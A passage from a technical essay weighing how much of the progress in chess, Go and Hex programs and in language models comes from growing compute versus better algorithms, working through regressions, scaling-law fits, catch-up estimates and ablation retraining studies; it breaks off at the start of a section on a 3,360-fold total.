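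hippke's own share for the Rebel comparison was lower still, at 23%, partly because home computers improved more slowly than the machines in the historical records. Rebel's compute grew 35-fold to 200-fold in 25 years, which is only 0.06 to 0.09 steps a year.

In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues test the common trend directly by regressing the change in Elo from one observation to the next on the change in compute, instead of comparing levels. The constant then absorbs any steady improvement in algorithms, so it no longer inflates the slope. The slope falls only from 246 to 209 in Go, but from 242 to 93 in chess, where the standard error is 55 and R-squared is 0.03. With these slopes, the yearly calculation attributes about 72% of the progress in Go and 35% in chess to compute. The earlier R-squared values had given compute a larger share in chess than in Go.

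The chess result is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. The estimated slope is within two standard errors of zero, and the typical error of the fit is 1,767 Elo, which is implausibly large for changes between successive programs. The appendix also uses 82 chess observations, while the main regression used 31. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test is hard to pass because it requires new hardware to improve play immediately, before programmers have adapted their software. The Go result is more reliable and suggests that most of the slope there is not due to a shared trend.

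### Grace's method of subtraction

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, took total progress, estimated what faster hardware had contributed, and treated the remainder as software. Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo a year over four decades. The difficult part was finding out how much a doubling of speed is worth, because her sources disagreed:

- In the 1970s Ken Thompson, the author of the chess program Belle, matched versions of it that searched to different depths. Each extra level was worth about 200 points up to a rating of 2000, and less above it. By another estimate, one more level takes six times the speed, so a doubling was worth about 77 points.
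- In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by 120 points on average. After subtracting estimates for the cores and the operating system, Grace had 0 to 30 points left for the doubling of speed.
- Chess forums commonly put a doubling of speed at 60 points.

If processor speed doubles every two years, these figures imply that hardware contributed between 0 and 39 of the 50 points a year. Grace called the evidence very noisy but consistent with hardware supplying about half of all progress. Half is near the middle of a range from zero to more than three-quarters, so that estimate is better treated as a judgement than a measurement.

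David Levy and Monroe Newborn noted that between 1978 and 1989, each extra level of search that hardware made possible came with a gain of 200 rating points. Grace rejected this as evidence of hardware's contribution because crediting hardware with the whole gain would mean software made no progress in eleven years. She found that implausible, since Rybka 4.1 was rated about 200 points above Rybka 1.1 on equivalent hardware. The same objection applies to the later regressions.

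Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. Three programs, Pachi, MoGo and FatMan, gained around 100 Elo per doubling of computation, with smaller gains from later doublings. Grace again concluded that hardware accounted for around half of the improvement. Her records from the Go server KGS did not hold hardware constant, and programmers tended to bring more powerful machines to important tournaments. The estimate is also weak because the doubling tests used programs from about 2008 and later that evaluate moves by simulating games, and older programs may have gained much less from a doubling.

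Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware across her six domains, of which only chess and Go are games. On those figures, hardware accounts for between half and two-thirds of the total. She warned that such estimates are often optimistic about algorithms because people notice problems on which progress is fast. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her range "with low confidence" and does not update it for developments after 2013, which were large in Go.

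### Two changes in Go

A chess program can roughly evaluate a position by counting pieces. Go has no comparably simple method, and it has far more possible continuations. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation, and it helps little if the program cannot evaluate the positions it reaches.

Monte Carlo tree search, which came into Go programs in 2006, made hand-written judgement much less important. In its basic form it repeats four steps thousands of times:

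1. Follow the most promising moves through the part of the game tree explored so far.
2. Add one new position to the tree.
3. Play the game out quickly from there to the end, with random or nearly random moves.
4. Record who won in every position along the path, so that moves with better results receive more attention.

With more compute, the program can play more games and estimate the value of each move more accurately. According to Thompson and colleagues, the method soon brought programs to the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9×9 board. In 2008 the developers of MoGo ran their program on supercomputers, and the cost of the hardware used to run Go programs jumped.

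This makes the credit hard to divide. The supercomputers would have helped much less with a program that could not use them, and Monte Carlo search would have achieved little on a machine too slow to simulate thousands of games. The gain came from combining the two, and a two-factor Shapley calculation would simply split the joint part equally between them. Better programming also still mattered within the new method, since FatMan needed 1,024 simulated games per move to play about as well as MoGo did with 64.

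Neural networks then replaced much of the random play. DeepMind's AlphaGo used networks to suggest moves and judge positions. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue used in chess, and say the true figure may be much higher.

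DeepMind's next programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned without records of human games. As Jones (2021) explains in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, the network starts untrained. A tree search improves on the network's moves, the program plays against itself using the improved moves, and the network trains on those games. The better network then makes the next search stronger.

Hernandez and Brown report that AlphaZero needed one-eighth of AlphaGo Zero's training compute to reach the same level in Go. The two programs are about a year apart, which implies that algorithmic progress doubled training efficiency every four months. They caution against comparing this with their 16-month doubling time for image recognition, because the gain in Go came mainly from one research group over a short time.

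They also think such comparisons miss the largest gains, because the comparisons start only after somebody has reached the target. In their view, scaling up DQN, an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play video games, could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more to reach AlphaGo's level. Nobody has tested this, but the eightfold saving does leave out whatever made AlphaGo possible.

### Trading training for search in Hex

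Andy Jones measured how far training compute can replace search compute in a self-taught program. He chose Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The rules are simple, the board can be any size, and the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played 1,024 games between each pair, about 700 million games in all. He set the top of the rating scale by fixing MoHex at zero Elo. Training took about 500 GPU-hours in total.

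Jones took the best rating any model reached at each amount of training compute. Between random and perfect play, this best rating rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute. A player with twice its opponent's training compute could expect to win roughly two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

All of these results used a search of 64 nodes per move. Jones then varied the search of finished 9×9 models from 1 node to 512. At a fixed playing strength, ten times as much training compute cut the search compute needed by a factor of about 15, until the search reached a single node. He had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that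 might come up.

We can roughly calculate when the extra training saves more compute than it uses. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which fitted new curves to Jones's search results, gives a figure of about 4.1 million FLOP per node for one of his networks. A search of 512 nodes then takes 2.1 × 10⁹ FLOP per move, and cutting it by a factor of 15 saves nearly 2 × 10⁹. Raising training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP adds 9 × 10¹⁶, so it takes about 46 million moves to save that much, which is a lot for one researcher but very little for a chess program with millions of users.

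### Other games scale differently

Neumann and Gros (*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, 2022) trained AlphaZero agents on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. The researchers repeated every training run six times and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

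They describe strength with a number γ, which is proportional to a player's odds of winning and relates to the rating by Elo = 400 × log₁₀ γ. In both games γ grew as a power of training compute C:

γ ∝ C^0.55, and therefore Elo = constant + 400 × 0.55 × log₁₀ C.

A tenfold increase in training compute was thus worth 220 Elo. The same formula gives an exponent of about 1.3, or 520 Elo, for Jones's Hex data. Neumann and Gros do not know why Hex is so different, but they mention that the games themselves differ and that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while they changed only the width. Their 220 points are close to the 242 and 246 in the historical records of chess and Go, probably by coincidence, since those records measure computing power during play, not training.

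In Connect Four, strength also rose with network size, in proportion to the number of parameters to the power 0.88, as long as training was long enough. The best network size therefore grows as compute to the power 0.62 (0.55/0.88), so with ten times the compute, the best network has about four times as many parameters. If the same rule held for Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have been up to 100 times too small for their training compute. Neumann and Gros are careful about this extrapolation, because those games are far larger and DeepMind used a different type of network.

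It also made sense to keep the networks small, because a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so the program can search fewer positions under a time limit. When Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four agents equal compute per move, larger networks played better only up to a certain size, which increased with the compute allowed per move.

More compute can make play worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros added checkers and Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds. In both games, ratings rose with network size and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings. In both games, many lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so late positions come up unusually often in training. The largest networks became better at these late positions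 and worse at the early ones, which matter more. The training method was probably the obstacle, but a developer who kept the old settings would have concluded that compute had stopped helping.

At the extreme, training replaces search entirely. Neumann and Gros discuss work by Ruoss and colleagues, who trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on annotated chess games. Such a model can choose a move directly from the position, without searching. Its accuracy on chess puzzles depended strongly on how the researchers selected the training positions. Sampling every position with equal probability worked better than sampling positions as often as they occur in human games. The choice of data therefore affects the result of a given amount of training, as it does for language models. When a strong engine provides the annotations, the compute it used for search also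 counts as training compute.

### Training compute hidden in the software

A swap experiment counts everything inside the program as software, including a trained network. If two Hex programs had identical code but one had been trained with ten times as much compute, that one would need only one-fifteenth of the search to play equally well on the same computer. An experimenter who counted only search nodes would report a 15-fold improvement in software, although the gain came entirely from training compute.

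At the rate Jones found in Hex, cutting search a hundredfold takes about 50 times as much training compute. Stockfish 18 made a larger saving than that over Houdini, but training alone does not explain it. Hand-written evaluation rules like Houdini's cannot improve with more training compute, so learning the evaluation was itself an algorithmic advance. The trade-off between training and search may also be different in chess.

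Much of the hidden training compute goes to search. In the AlphaZero agents that Neumann and Gros trained in 2022, the network evaluated about 2,000 positions during self-play for each time it trained on one. The finished network condenses the results of a huge number of searches, so a program that uses it benefits from them without repeating them.

The historical regressions also omit training compute, because Thompson and colleagues measured positions per second in chess and hardware speed in Go. In their records, AlphaGo Zero has a rating of 5135, against 3800 for the best human player, and much of its strength came from training. Since the regression leaves out that compute, this part of its strength looks like an algorithmic gain. Counting positions per second also understates the compute of neural chess programs, which do more work on each position.

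An experimenter with access to the training code could separate the two contributions:

1. Measure how much less search the new program needs to match the old one.
2. Retrain the new program's network with a training budget that a team could have afforded when the old program appeared.
3. Measure the saving in search again. What remains is due to better methods.
4. Divide the original saving by the remaining one to get the part due to training compute.

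Suppose the ordinary swap experiment credits software with a 100-fold saving, and the older training budget is one-tenth of the new one. At the exchange rate between training and search in Hex, the retrained program would need 15 times as much search, which leaves a 6.7-fold saving from better methods. Measured in doublings, training compute would account for 59% of the saving originally credited to software. In a comparison with the 1990s, the training compute available then might be too small to train a useful network. The gain would then depend on the new method and the extra compute together, as it did with Monte Carlo search in Go.

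## Fitting the split for language models to published results

The chess and Go regressions used only computing power to predict playing strength, so the slope for compute also included the effect of any steady improvement in algorithms. For language models, Ho and colleagues fitted one formula that includes both the size of each model and its publication date, following the method Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image recognition.

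The researchers gathered more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 of them themselves. The fit needs each model's score, publication date, number of parameters and training text size. This requirement left 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and the main fit uses at most three from any one paper.

The scores come from tests on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and on the older Penn Treebank. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20, for example, means a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0, which is the loss from guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

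### A scaling law with the date added

The formula starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss per token.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its training text become.
- A and B set the size of the errors that come from a limited model and limited data.
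- α and β set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow.

Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data, and that this bonus grows at a constant rate. A model published t years after a reference year then performs as if it had N × e^(g_N × t) parameters and D × e^(g_D × t) training tokens, where g_N and g_D are the yearly rates of progress. Substituting these into the scaling law gives

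L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × t),

where α_year = α × g_N and β_year = β × g_D.

The researchers compared about 90 versions of this formula by cross-validation, which means fitting a version to all the models but one, predicting the result for the one left out, and repeating this for every model. In the version they chose, each test collection has its own A and B, while the exponents and yearly rates are the same for all three. They set E to zero because they could not determine it from the data. This version's R-squared on left-out models is about 0.91.

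### From the coefficients to a doubling time

The fit gives α = 0.068, α_year = 0.004, β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036. The doubling time follows in three steps:

1. Divide each yearly coefficient by its exponent. Parameter efficiency grew at 0.004/0.068, or 0.06 a year, and data efficiency at 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 a year.
2. Add the two rates. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grew at 0.96 a year from algorithms alone.
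3. Divide ln 2 by the sum. The result is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on many random resamples of their data and found a median halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed to reach a given loss, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the median, the compute needed falls 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to threefold. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

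The estimate of total algorithmic progress is more reliable than the estimates of its two parts, parameters and data. Neither yearly coefficient differs significantly from zero by itself, because most of the progress is attributed to parameters in some resamples and to data in others. When one coefficient goes up, the other goes down, so their combined effect stays fairly stable. The coefficients are therefore weak evidence that algorithmic progress came mainly from using data better.

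A smooth trend may also hide jumps. Ho and colleagues let the rate of progress change once, tried different years for the change, and found a pronounced difference only around the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. In a separate fit, they estimate that switching to the transformer had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.2 at the scale of the largest models, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the algorithmic progress since 2014, counted in doublings.

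### Why fast progress can earn a small share

With a doubling time of 7.8 months, the trend implies an algorithmic gain of about 22,000-fold, or 14.4 doublings, from 2014 to 2023. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold, or 19.9 doublings, so it supplied 58% of the growth in effective compute. Its share would be 44% with a doubling time of 4.5 months and 72% with one of 14.3 months, the two ends of the main interval.

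Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for pairs of models, dividing the predicted improvement among more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. Across all pairs, scaling accounts for 60 to 95% of that improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40%.

One row of their table compares a 2012 recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time, with a 2016 LSTM, a recurrent network with a better memory. More parameters account for 12.7% of the improvement, more data for 46.5%, better use of parameters for 4.9% and better use of data for 35.9%. Scaling therefore accounts for 59% and algorithms for 41%. In the row comparing a 2018 transformer with GPT-3, the four figures are 56.8%, 35.9%, 0.8% and 6.4%, so scaling accounts for 93% and algorithms for 7%.

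The formula uses the same rate of algorithmic progress in every row, but the pairs differ in how fast the models grew. Multiplying both parameters and data by ten lowers the logarithms of the two error terms by a total of (0.068 + 0.040) × ln 10, or 0.25. Each year of algorithmic progress lowers them by a total of 0.004 + 0.036, or 0.04.

| | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Years between the models | 4 | 2 |
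| Growth in parameters and in data | 10-fold each | 1,000-fold each |
| Reduction from scale | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Reduction from algorithms | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Algorithms' share | 39% | 10% |

These shares only approximate Shapley values, but they cover nearly the same range as the published ones. In both columns, algorithms halve the compute requirement every 8.7 months. If two famous models came out close together and the second is far larger than the first, comparing them will always give algorithms a small share.

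The shares also depend on how algorithmic progress is divided between parameters and data, and that division is unstable. In the fitted formula, doubling the parameters cuts the first error term by 4.6%, while doubling the data cuts the second by 2.7%. Nearly all the algorithmic progress went into the second term. If progress at the same overall rate had gone entirely into parameters, the algorithms' shares in the table would be 51% and 15%. The Shapley percentages are therefore less certain than the doubling time they seem to follow from.

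### What the records cannot separate

Including the date solves the problem of the chess regressions only if size and date vary independently. Suppose training data had grown at a constant rate r, so that ln D = r × t. The data term would then depend on (β × r + β_year) × t, and any values of β and β_year that gave the same β × r + β_year would fit equally well. The estimate therefore depends on models that depart from the trend, such as small models published late. Such models are scarce for the early years, because Ho and colleagues had little data from before 2017.

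The formula also includes the number of tokens but not their quality, so the algorithmic trend includes gains from better training text. In Patel and Han's small models, better text mattered more than better methods.

The 22,000-fold saving comes from extending a trend across nine years. Nobody has observed a saving that large, and the records contain no gain of even 10,000-fold, partly because hardly anyone trained enormous models with the methods of 2014. This calculation also assumes that a method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute on the basis of controlled retraining.

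Directly comparing models that perform about equally well gives a rough check. The compute needed to roughly match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months. For Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, it halved every 6.9 months, and for Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model from 2019, every 14.9 months. These figures support rapid progress, but the rate varies by a factor of 2.5 depending on the target model.

Finally, papers differ in how they split text into tokens and how much preceding text they let the model see during testing. Allowing for vocabulary size barely changed the doubling time, to 8.0 months. The length of the preceding text matters more. By a rough calculation, the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts could be 10 to 60% as large as the drop from all measured algorithmic progress. Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose of the estimate, since making long contexts practical was itself an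 advance in algorithms.

### Whitfill's objection

The formula treats all models published on the same day as having the same algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories' algorithms differ, and that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. As a result, the off-trend models on which the estimate depends are not a random sample.

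The direction of the error depends on which laboratories use the most data. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, loss falls as D rises partly because the methods are better, but the formula attributes the whole fall to D. The estimated exponent β is then too high and the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, is too low. But a laboratory with much better methods might lead the field with a modest amount of data and see no reason to collect more. In that case, the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

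Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dates and dataset sizes, setting the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of the algorithms was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously, since they depend on the assumed differences between laboratories.

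One comparison suggests that the published growth rate for data efficiency is too high. Experiments that kept the algorithms fixed found a β of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Dividing β_year by 0.37 instead of 0.04 would make data efficiency grow nine times more slowly, so it would double in about seven years rather than nine months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

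A ninefold correction is probably too large. Kaplan and colleagues also held algorithms fixed in their 2020 scaling experiments, and found that loss falls with compute to the power 0.048, close to the 0.05 implied by Ho and colleagues' coefficients. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate is around 0.3. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of model sizes in their data, over which the two laws have similar slopes. Leaving irreducible loss out of the fit could also explain the gap, but adding it hardly changed the exponents.

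Later evidence supports the premise that laboratories differ. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers' own techniques change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. Differences of that size could distort the trend considerably in either direction. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, concedes in Epoch AI's essay that the objection is potentially devastating.

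The essay also reports a wider interval for the study, calculated after the data were updated. It runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, with the central estimate still at about threefold. The original interval corresponds to 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold, which is close to the original interval and therefore probably too narrow.

### Benchmark scores instead of loss

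*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures models by their ability on practical tests instead of by loss. It combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. This puts old and new models on the same scale even if no single test suits both.

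The rate of algorithmic progress comes from the relation C = k × ln F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data:

1. Take a family of models that share a training recipe but differ in compute, and measure the slope k. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, give an average of 0.168.
2. Use this k to calculate b for the models at the frontier of capability.
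3. Measure how fast b rises. It gained 0.297 a year.
4. Convert the gain into compute: e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the compute requirement fell about 6-fold a year.

Estimating k within a family removes much of the confusion between scale and date, but the result then depends on twelve models. If k is 0.20, as in the Llama 2 family, compute requirements fell 4-fold a year. If k is 0.12, as in the Llama 3.1 family, they fell 20-fold a year, because a weaker effect of compute means that more of the improvement came from algorithms. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1-fold (no fall) to 50-fold a year. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

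They also estimated k from all models with known compute at once, which gave 0.22 and a fall of only 2.7-fold a year. This slope is too steep and the rate too low, for the same reason as in the chess and Go regressions.

By the same figures, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, of which algorithms at fixed compute would account for about 0.3, or 54%. The remaining 0.25 is close to what growth in compute would contribute. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that growth at about 5-fold a year, and 0.168 × ln 5 is 0.27. However, the range for the algorithmic part is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so its share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths.

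Algorithms have a larger share here than in Ho and colleagues' study, but the two results do not contradict each other. Benchmark scores benefit from training on instructions and from reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Ho and colleagues deliberately left out these and other improvements made after the main training run.

### Catching up with less compute

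*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a still higher estimate. It measures how quickly the compute others need to reach an existing level of capability falls. This catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers know that the goal is possible and can train on the output of the first model to reach it.

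The procedure is simple:

1. Choose a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
2. List each model that reached the score with less training compute than any before it.
3. Fit a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date.
4. Repeat for other scores and average the slopes.

For models from 2023 to 2025, the median slope is a 16-fold reduction a year. The weighted average is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. The median is the safer summary because the weighted average would be only 25-fold without one score level, 45 points. The fitted reduction at that level is 30,000-fold a year, in a series that starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute.

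A commenter on the full version of the post on LessWrong objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B drove the result, since both used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed them and still found an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. The commenter accepted this but still argued that the method is unreliable because its estimates range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

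The estimate could also be too high. The procedure picks out the model with the lowest compute at each level, so errors that understate a model's compute tend to determine the trend. Some apparent outliers turned out to be mistakes in the database. Newer developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmarks, or trained them on text that contains the questions.

Reasoning causes a different problem because it moves compute from training to use. As a check, the author compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model writes far more tokens per answer and costs more to run, so only part of this gain counts toward a lower total cost.

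Distillation, which trains a small model to copy a larger one, also leaves some compute uncounted. Epoch AI's essay describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Leaving that out is a serious error in a forecast of what a leading laboratory could achieve on fixed compute, but it is harmless for a regulator who wants to know how soon small developers with access to the larger model can match a dangerous capability.

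The author and the critic ended up with similar forecasts. The author expected the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold, and the critic's forecast was about 13-fold.

### Which rate answers which question

Similar estimates can be misleading when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three nearly equal halving times: eight months from Ho and colleagues' study, six months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and seven and a half months from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last is based on the price of running finished models, which fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year for a given benchmark score, and about 3-fold after the researchers restricted the data to open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. It therefore does not confirm a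 3-fold yearly fall in training compute.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | What falls | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on three text collections | Training compute | 2.7-fold | 1.5 to 64 (revised) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark capability | Training compute at the frontier | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Score on one benchmark index | Training compute of the cheapest model | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (judgement) |
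| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score | Price of use, adjusted for hardware | 3-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the last range, a 90% interval for one science benchmark. In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year for all training, including the stages after the main run, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He bases this on judgement because developers publish little about the compute they use in the later stages.

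Results from 2026 suggest that the split between compute and algorithms depends heavily on whether one looks at the largest models or at smaller ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that frontier training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the sample period, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry added a factor of 7.5. Counted in doublings, the shared improvements make up 19% of the combined gain. Yet the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold. Shared algorithmic improvements can therefore make a small contribution at the frontier in the same years that smaller models catch up very rapidly.

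The rate of algorithmic progress also seems to depend on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the upper limit of models' scores at each level of pre-training compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models also described later ones well. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with algorithms making compute several times more effective each year on every language task, because the other limits should then have risen too, at least where scores still had room to improve.

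These rates don't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, for example because researchers need compute to test ideas. If so, a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and a forecast that only subtracted compute's historical share from the trend would be too optimistic.

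## Retraining old and new language models to see which changes mattered

Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold algorithmic gain is a single total, so it doesn't show which inventions produced the gain or whether a developer with a small budget would have benefited as much as one with a large budget. Gundlach and colleagues investigated both questions by retraining small models with older and newer methods on the same text. They have revised their figures since the first version of November 2025, and the figures here come from the latest version.

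### Removing one component at a time

Researchers call a test that removes one part of a system an ablation. It has four steps:

1. Train a small modern transformer, here with 3.6 million parameters and 20 tokens of web text per parameter.
2. Replace one modern component with an older equivalent, try several learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters), and train again.
3. Find the compute each version needs to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version achieved.
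4. Divide the older version's compute by the modern version's.

| Modern component | What it replaces | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (keeping the network's internal numbers in a steady range) before each block | The same step after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
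| SwiGLU, a function inside each block | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

No single improvement made to the transformer since 2017 halves the compute needed, and together they reduce it by less than their separate gains suggest. Multiplying those gains gives 3.55, but a transformer with none of the improvements needed only 1.33 times as much compute as one with all of them. Compared with an LSTM, the recurrent design that came before the transformer, the product is 21.7 but the actual gain is 7.9.

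Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the original Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Removing one component from a well-matched set therefore exaggerates that component's importance.

The size of the exaggeration is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gave 2.7 for the improvements since 2017, much closer to the predicted 3.55, and 5.9 for the gain over the LSTM.

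Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, instead added components to an old design, GPT-2, and found a joint gain close to the product of the separate gains. In a version with about 50 million parameters, layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to run the transformer's attention step) had separate gains of 1.84, 1.87 and 1.06. Their product was 3.65 and the joint gain was 3.48. In a version with about 110 million parameters, the product was 1.92 and the joint gain 1.80. Multiplying separate gains may therefore be acceptable when tests add components to a common baseline, but misleading when they remove components from a finished design.

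Some advances were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9 they measured gives about 76, which is about 1/290 of the 22,000 they set out to explain.

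### A gain that grows with compute

To see whether larger models benefit more, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute C:

- Transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

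Because the transformer's exponent is larger, its advantage grows with compute. The gain at a given loss follows in four steps:

1. Choose a remaining loss of 3.4, which corresponds to a total loss of 5.3.
2. Solve the transformer's formula for C. It needs (86.2/3.4)^(1/0.093), or 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.
3. Do the same for the LSTM. It needs (39.7/3.4)^(1/0.067), or 8.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.
4. Divide the second figure by the first. The gain is about 7.

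To reach a remaining loss of 2.5, the transformer needs 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and the LSTM needs 8.4 × 10¹⁷, so the gain is about 25-fold. The published gains, which use unrounded exponents, are 7.9-fold and 29-fold.

More generally, if the old method has exponent α_old and the new one α_new, the gain of the new method at compute C is

gain = k × C^(α_new/α_old − 1),

where k is a constant. With equal exponents, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. Here the power is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

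The other changes showed little or no such growth. A transformer trained with SGD improved with compute at nearly the same rate as one trained with AdamW. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as equal to 0.093, which is reasonable within their experiments, but a difference of that size would roughly double the value of those improvements over seven orders of magnitude.

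Sanderson and colleagues tested the same idea by sorting innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. Multi-query attention and sparse attention, two techniques meant to make attention more efficient, made the smaller model less efficient, with gains below 1 (0.67 and 0.52). In the larger model, the gains rose to 0.93 and 0.96. This rise supports scale dependence, but the measurements are weak. The larger model ended with a loss of 3.42 with sparse attention and 3.54 without it. Under the researchers' definition, a lower loss means a gain above 1, so the reported gain of 0.96 and the reported losses cannot both be right.

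The joint gain from the supposedly compute-independent techniques also changed with scale, falling from 3.48 at the smaller size to 1.80 at the larger. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a small experiment can evidently overstate an improvement as well as understate it.

### How the total reaches 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Counted in doublings, the total divides as follows:

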